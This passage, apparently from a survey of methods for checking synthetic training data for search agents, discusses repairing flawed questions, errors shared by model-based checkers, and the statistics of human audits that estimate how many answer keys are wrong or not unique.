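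Deng and colleagues choose a repair based on how their test agent performs. If the agent solves a draft in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, FORT treats the draft as prone to shortcuts and makes it harder. It may replace pieces of evidence that appear on the same page, remove a very selective fact, or hide a searchable name or number. If the agent names the answer before finding evidence, FORT changes the starting entity or the path of evidence. If the agent can't solve the draft, FORT narrows vague clues, removes ambiguity, or restores a missing condition.

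Each draft can be repaired once, and the agent then tries the repaired draft under the same search settings. The 30-call threshold triggers a repair but doesn't exclude a question from the final dataset.

| Type of draft | Fixed | Retrieval calls, before → after | Round in which the answer first appears, before → after | Answer named before evidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to shortcuts | 70% | 28.7 → 55.6 | 5.4 → 12.1 | 15.7% → 12.4% |
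| Initially unsolved | 40% | unsolved → 87.2 | unsolved → 21.2 | unsolved → 1.7% |

The repairs nearly doubled the search effort for shortcut-prone drafts but did much less to stop the agent from naming the answer early. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try, and one that finishes unusually quickly may take longer the next time. The comparison doesn't include a control group of unchanged drafts that the agent tried again. Still, the manual audit found a large improvement in uniqueness among the repaired unsolved drafts, which a second try alone wouldn't produce.

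Making a question clearer can also cause the pipeline to accept a wrong key. Suppose the key is Hallin Ness, but the question gives the wrong decade for it. If the pipeline adds that the tower is 36 metres tall, the agent may settle on Hallin Ness and ignore the conflicting date. The pipeline would then count the draft as fixed, although the date still doesn't match the key.

### When models share the same errors

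Agreement between models is good evidence that an answer key is correct only if the models tend to make different mistakes. In *SAGE*, a Gemini model writes and solves the questions, and an earlier Gemini version judges the answers. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies its agents' instructions and model versions, but the agents may still share many errors. If the question writer and the solver both confuse two people with the same name, the solver can confirm a wrong key. A judge with the same confusion may treat two different people as a match.

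In the first filtering example, the solver matched 10% of wrong keys, and 2.9% of the remaining keys were wrong. If shared errors raised the solver's match rate on wrong keys to 30%, about 8% of the remaining keys would be wrong. A second check with the original pass rates would reduce the share of wrong keys from 2.9% to 0.5% if its errors were independent of the first check's. If it always gave the same verdict as the first, the share would stay at 2.9%.

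Thakur and colleagues use Qwen and OpenAI models in ORBIT's second stage to avoid the bias of DeepSeek checking its own work. But those models read pages that DeepSeek selected, so while they may catch its reading errors, a page about the wrong person could mislead all of them. A more independent check would have a different model find its own evidence.

The cost of checking varies widely. Thakur and colleagues did not pay for search or model services, but generating the original pairs took two to three months. A check like the one in *TRACE* needs one extra model call per candidate, while repeated web searches cost much more. At SearchGym's estimated price, the searches for five failed attempts at a hard question cost about 60 cents, more than 50 times InfoSeek's cost per question produced.

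Human reviewers can notice errors that related models share. Zhao and colleagues had professional annotators check that the clues were coherent and not redundant, and that the answer was correct and unique. The BrowseComp-Plus annotators needed 24 minutes per question. At that rate, reviewing all 44,100 of ORBIT's original pairs would take about 17,600 hours, and reviewing only the 7,300 that failed the second stage would take about 2,900. The smaller review would recover sound questions but miss errors the models agreed on, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the questions that passed.

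## Measuring how many answer keys are wrong

Filtering lowers the share of bad answer keys but doesn't show how many are left, because the solvers used for filtering also make mistakes. To find out, people have to check a sample of the finished questions by hand.

### Designing an audit

Estimating the error rate for the whole set requires a random sample. Checking only suspicious questions finds more errors per hour, but it can't give that rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly according to the key. It acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown.

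*SALUS* (2026) gives an error rate for BIRD, the dataset of database queries that Zhu and Kang used in their training experiments. Reviewers checked 200 random tasks out of the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and found errors in 68, or 34%. Zhu and Kang had corrected 62% of the BIRD pairs they checked. The rates may differ because the samples came from parts of the dataset that differ in quality, or because the reviewers disagreed about what counts as an error.

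An audit therefore needs published definitions. Deng and colleagues score each question on four properties, which the table illustrates with the invented lighthouses.

| Property | What the annotator checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the key is true for the complete question | the key is Hallin Ness, which was lit in the wrong decade |
| Supported | the stored evidence establishes the key | no stored page gives the height of Carrow Point |
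| Unique | no plausible alternative meets every clue | the height clue is missing, so Skellin Rock also fits |
| Unambiguous | no other reading leads to a different answer | "the highest light" could mean the tallest tower or the lamp farthest above the sea |

Separate verdicts are useful because these failures need different repairs. For example, saving another page can fix missing support, while a question with a second valid answer usually needs another clue. Annotators also shouldn't know how the pipeline treated a question, because they may expect a repaired one to be sound.

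### FORT's audit

Deng and colleagues randomly chose 50 questions from each of three groups: questions that FORT accepted without changes, and shortcut-prone drafts and initially unsolved drafts that it successfully repaired. Three annotators with graduate-level research training independently judged each question, along with the original draft of each repaired question, for a total of 250 versions. They used the answer key and the supporting evidence, saw the versions in random order, and didn't know which group a question belonged to or whether they were reading the draft or the repair.

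| Group | Version | Correct | Supported | Unique | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | final | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shortcut-prone | before repair | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Shortcut-prone | after repair | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Initially unsolved | before repair | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Initially unsolved | after repair | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

The repairs very probably helped. Among the initially unsolved drafts, the number with a unique answer rose from 36 to 45, and each question counts for two percentage points. The table doesn't show how many questions changed in each direction. If nine improved and none got worse, a split that uneven would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. In the least favourable case, 14 improved and five got worse, which would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

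Repairing shortcut-prone drafts may have made the questions slightly worse, since one to three more failed on each property. Making clues vaguer would be expected to have this effect, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The table also omits the share of questions that pass all four checks, which is the number that matters most to a developer. In the accepted group of 50, two questions failed on correctness, two on support, three on uniqueness and four on clarity. The share that passes all four is therefore between 78% (39 questions), if no question failed more than one check, and 92% (46 questions), if the failures overlap as much as possible. For the repaired unsolved drafts, the range is 64% to 88%.

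### From 50 questions to a whole dataset

A sample of 50 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If a share p of n sampled questions pass, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the share in the whole group:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, a range calculated this way contains the true share about 95% of the time.

| Questions with a unique answer | Observed share | 95% interval |
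|---|---|---|
| 47 of 50 (accepted unchanged) | 94% | 84% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 (unsolved, after repair) | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 36 of 50 (unsolved, before repair) | 72% | 58% to 83% |

The audit therefore can't establish that accepted questions are better than repaired ones. Precision improves slowly with sample size. If about 5% of keys are wrong, measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 questions, and to within one point about 1,800. The BrowseComp-Plus annotators needed 24 minutes per question. At that rate, these audits would take about 180 and 730 hours with one annotator per question.

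To get a rate for the whole dataset, each group's rate has to be weighted by the group's share of the questions:

dataset rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of the final questions were accepted unchanged, 30% are repaired shortcut-prone drafts and 20% are repaired unsolved drafts. The share with a unique answer is then

0.5 × 94% + 0.3 × 92% + 0.2 × 90% = 92.6%

with a margin of error of about four points. Because the three rates are so close, any other weights would give between 90% and 94%.

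The weights matter much more when a pipeline keeps unsolved drafts without repairing them. If a dataset were 20% unsolved drafts and 80% accepted questions, 89.6% of its questions would have a unique answer. The unsolved drafts would make up more than half of the questions with several answers.

The audit gives no error rate for the drafts that FORT failed to repair, which were 30% of the shortcut-prone drafts and 60% of the unsolved ones. The unrepaired shortcut-prone drafts can still enter the final dataset. The drafts that remain unsolved can't supply successful runs for an agent to imitate, but a developer who used every FORT draft for reinforcement learning would include them.

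### Errors in a benchmark written by people

The best-documented error counts for browsing questions come from BrowseComp. They don't measure errors in synthetic training data, but they show what different kinds of checking can find. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues removed about a third of the original questions:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| (original benchmark) | | 1,266 |
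| o3 gave no usable evidence, because of formatting errors or low confidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| at least one cited page failed to download | 137 | 1,005 |
| the question failed human verification | 175 | 830 |

Most of these removals don't imply a bad answer key. Questions most often failed human verification because annotators couldn't find enough evidence, even though they were told to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The 42 questions that needed Google Maps may also have been sound. The 13 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers were flawed, as were an unspecified number whose question and answer didn't match.

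If the 42 and the 13 all belong to the human verification stage, 120 other questions failed there. The 13 known ambiguous questions are 1.3% of the 1,005 that annotators checked. If the 120 others also had bad keys, the share with bad keys would be 13%. The removals alone can't narrow that range.

*FineVerify* still reports ten errors in a random sample of 200 questions from the cleaned benchmark. Six are the questions with several acceptable answers described earlier. The other four contain inconsistencies, such as a clue that confuses an article's author with an award winner of the same name. At the same rate, the full set of 830 questions would contain about 40 errors, three times the number of ambiguous questions (13) that Chen and colleagues removed.

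The true rate is probably above 5%, because the reviewers inspected only the questions that the program had flagged. It flagged a question in two situations:

- A model gave the keyed answer, but the program couldn't confirm every clue for it.
- Models gave several different answers, and more than one of them met every clue.

A wrong key can escape both tests. Suppose the key is Hallin Ness, but every model answers Carrow Point. The program never tests Hallin Ness, and it finds only one answer that meets all the clues. Two reviewers also had to agree before counting an error, which excludes false alarms but may also exclude some real errors that are hard to prove.

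*SALUS* suggests a way to estimate what a flagging program misses. Its researchers use their random sample to measure the program's precision (the share of flagged tasks that are really wrong) and its recall (the share of wrong tasks that it flags). In its simplest form, the correction is

error rate = share flagged × precision / recall

For *FineVerify*, human reviewers removed the program's false alarms, leaving confirmed errors in 5% of the sample. If the program caught half of all errors, the true rate would be 10%. To measure the program's recall, reviewers would also have to check the questions it didn't flag.

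This correction works best on data with many errors. *SALUS* had 68 errors from which to estimate recall. A random sample of 200 browsing questions might contain only ten errors. If the program found five of them, its recall could plausibly be from 24% to 76%, so a confirmed error rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 7% to 21%.

### QUEST's audit and the tasks it left out

*QUEST* reports a careful audit of synthetic training data, though its tasks don't have a single stored answer. Each task instead has a hierarchy of criteria that an answer must meet, called a rubric tree, and a generated program that checks answers against it. Ten annotators examined 100 tasks with verifiable answers, and each task could take them more than an hour. Some rubrics had over 100 criteria, and some programs had over 2,000 lines of code.

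| What the annotators checked | Passed |
|---|---|
| The criteria are valid and relevant | 99% |
| The question is clear, solvable and faithful to the criteria | 99% |
| The program applies the criteria correctly | 97% |
| The final answer in the training run is correct | 100% |

The annotators found one criterion with an answer wrongly built into it, one question that omitted a required condition, and two programs that added extra conditions. So at most four of the 100 tasks were flawed, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The annotators did not judge whether each answer was unique, since a rubric can accept several different answers.

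However, all 100 audited tasks came from the data for imitation learning, which contains only tasks that a teacher model had completed. The teacher attempted each task five times and retried its failures with feedback from the grading program. The audit didn't cover the 864 verifiable tasks that the teacher never completed, which were used for reinforcement learning instead.

Flaws are probably more common among those 864 tasks. In an earlier check of 50 grading programs, two didn't run and six applied the criteria incorrectly. *QUEST* attributes the better results in the final audit to selecting tasks that the teacher completed. But that selection doesn't discard the failed tasks, so some faulty ones probably ended up in the reinforcement learning set. FORT's audit also suggests that failed tasks are more often flawed, since its unsolved drafts were much less likely than its accepted questions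 to have a unique answer.

The table lists these results alongside the check of BrowseComp-ZH described at the beginning. The audits looked for different flaws, so their figures shouldn't be ranked against one another.

| Questions | Type | Number in sample | Flaws found | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORT, accepted unchanged | synthetic training data | 50 | 4% wrong keys, 6% with several answers | small sample |
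| QUEST, verifiable tasks | synthetic training data | 100 | at most 4% with any flaw | leaves out tasks the teacher never completed |
| BrowseComp-Plus | human-written benchmark | 200 | 5% with an error | reviewers saw only flagged questions |
| BrowseComp-ZH | human-written benchmark | 404 | 28% with several answers | includes only alternatives that an AI system proposed |

The hand review of ORBIT's rejected pairs measures how many sound questions the filter rejected, not how many wrong answer keys remain among the questions it kept.

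### What solver accuracy can bound

Running a solver on the questions is much cheaper than an audit, and it sets an upper limit on the share of wrong keys. Let A be the share of questions on which the solver matches the key, w the share of wrong keys, and f the share of wrong keys that the solver matches anyway. The solver's failures include every wrong key that it doesn't match, so 1 − A is at least w(1 − f), and

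w ≤ (1 − A) / (1 − f)

In Deng and colleagues' comparison of datasets, the weaker solver matched 97.5% of InfoSeek's answer keys. If it never matches a wrong key, at most 2.5% of the tested keys are wrong. If it makes some of the same mistakes as the question writer and matches half of the wrong keys, at most 5% are wrong.

The same solver matched 60.5% of FORT's keys, so the upper limit on the share of false keys is at least 39.5%. The audit found wrong keys in only 4% to 6% of each final group, so this limit is nearly useless for hard questions. It also covers only false keys, because a solver can match the key even when the question has ten other correct answers.

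A solver's accuracy alone can't show how many of its misses are due to hard questions and how many to wrong keys. If the solver never matches a wrong key, its accuracy is about 59% both when 2% of keys are wrong and it gets 60% of the questions with correct keys right, and when 10% of keys are wrong and it gets 65% of those questions right.

Even a capable solver's disagreement with the key doesn't always show that the key is wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* lists about 95 counting and listing questions on which such a system disagreed with the key but reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

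A developer can use the solver's results to plan an audit instead. Suppose the solver's answer matches the key on 60% of questions, and hand checks of a sample from each group find wrong keys in 3% of the matching questions and 20% of the others. The dataset's estimated error rate is then 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.8%. Checking only the matching questions would have given 3%, and checking only the others would have given 20%. A developer with time for 200 checks would get the most precise estimate by using about 120 of them on the non-matching questions, where the error rate takes more checks to estimate to the same precision.

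### Why audits undercount second answers

As with automated checks, when an annotator judges an answer "unique", it usually means only that they searched for rival answers and found none. If annotators mark 6% of questions "not unique", and they find a rival in half the cases where one exists, then 12% of questions actually have a rival answer.

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions with ambiguous names, gives some evidence of the difficulty. Annotators agreed less about whether answers were correct when the questions were ambiguous, even though their task for those questions had been simplified to reduce the work.

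Majority voting makes the undercount worse. If three annotators each have an independent 40% chance of finding a rival answer that exists, at least one of them finds it 78% of the time, but two or more find it only 35% of the time. One documented rival should therefore be enough to fail a question, once the other annotators have confirmed that it meets every clue. Deng and colleagues report a single percentage for each property but don't explain how they combined their three annotators' verdicts.

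Annotators also need a way to record doubt. LoHoSearch let its annotators mark the uniqueness of an answer as unconfirmed, and they did so for 29.2% of the benchmark's questions. If they had been forced to choose between "unique" and "not unique", they would probably have marked most of those answers "unique".

An auditor can estimate how many rivals the annotators miss by planting questions known to have a second answer. For example, deleting the height clue from the lighthouse question makes Skellin Rock a valid answer too. If annotators catch 12 of 20 planted questions, they find about 60% of rivals, and an observed rate of 6% becomes an estimated 10%. With only 20 planted questions, the corrected figure could be from about 8% to 16%. This estimate would still be too low if the planted rivals are easier to find than those on obscure websites.
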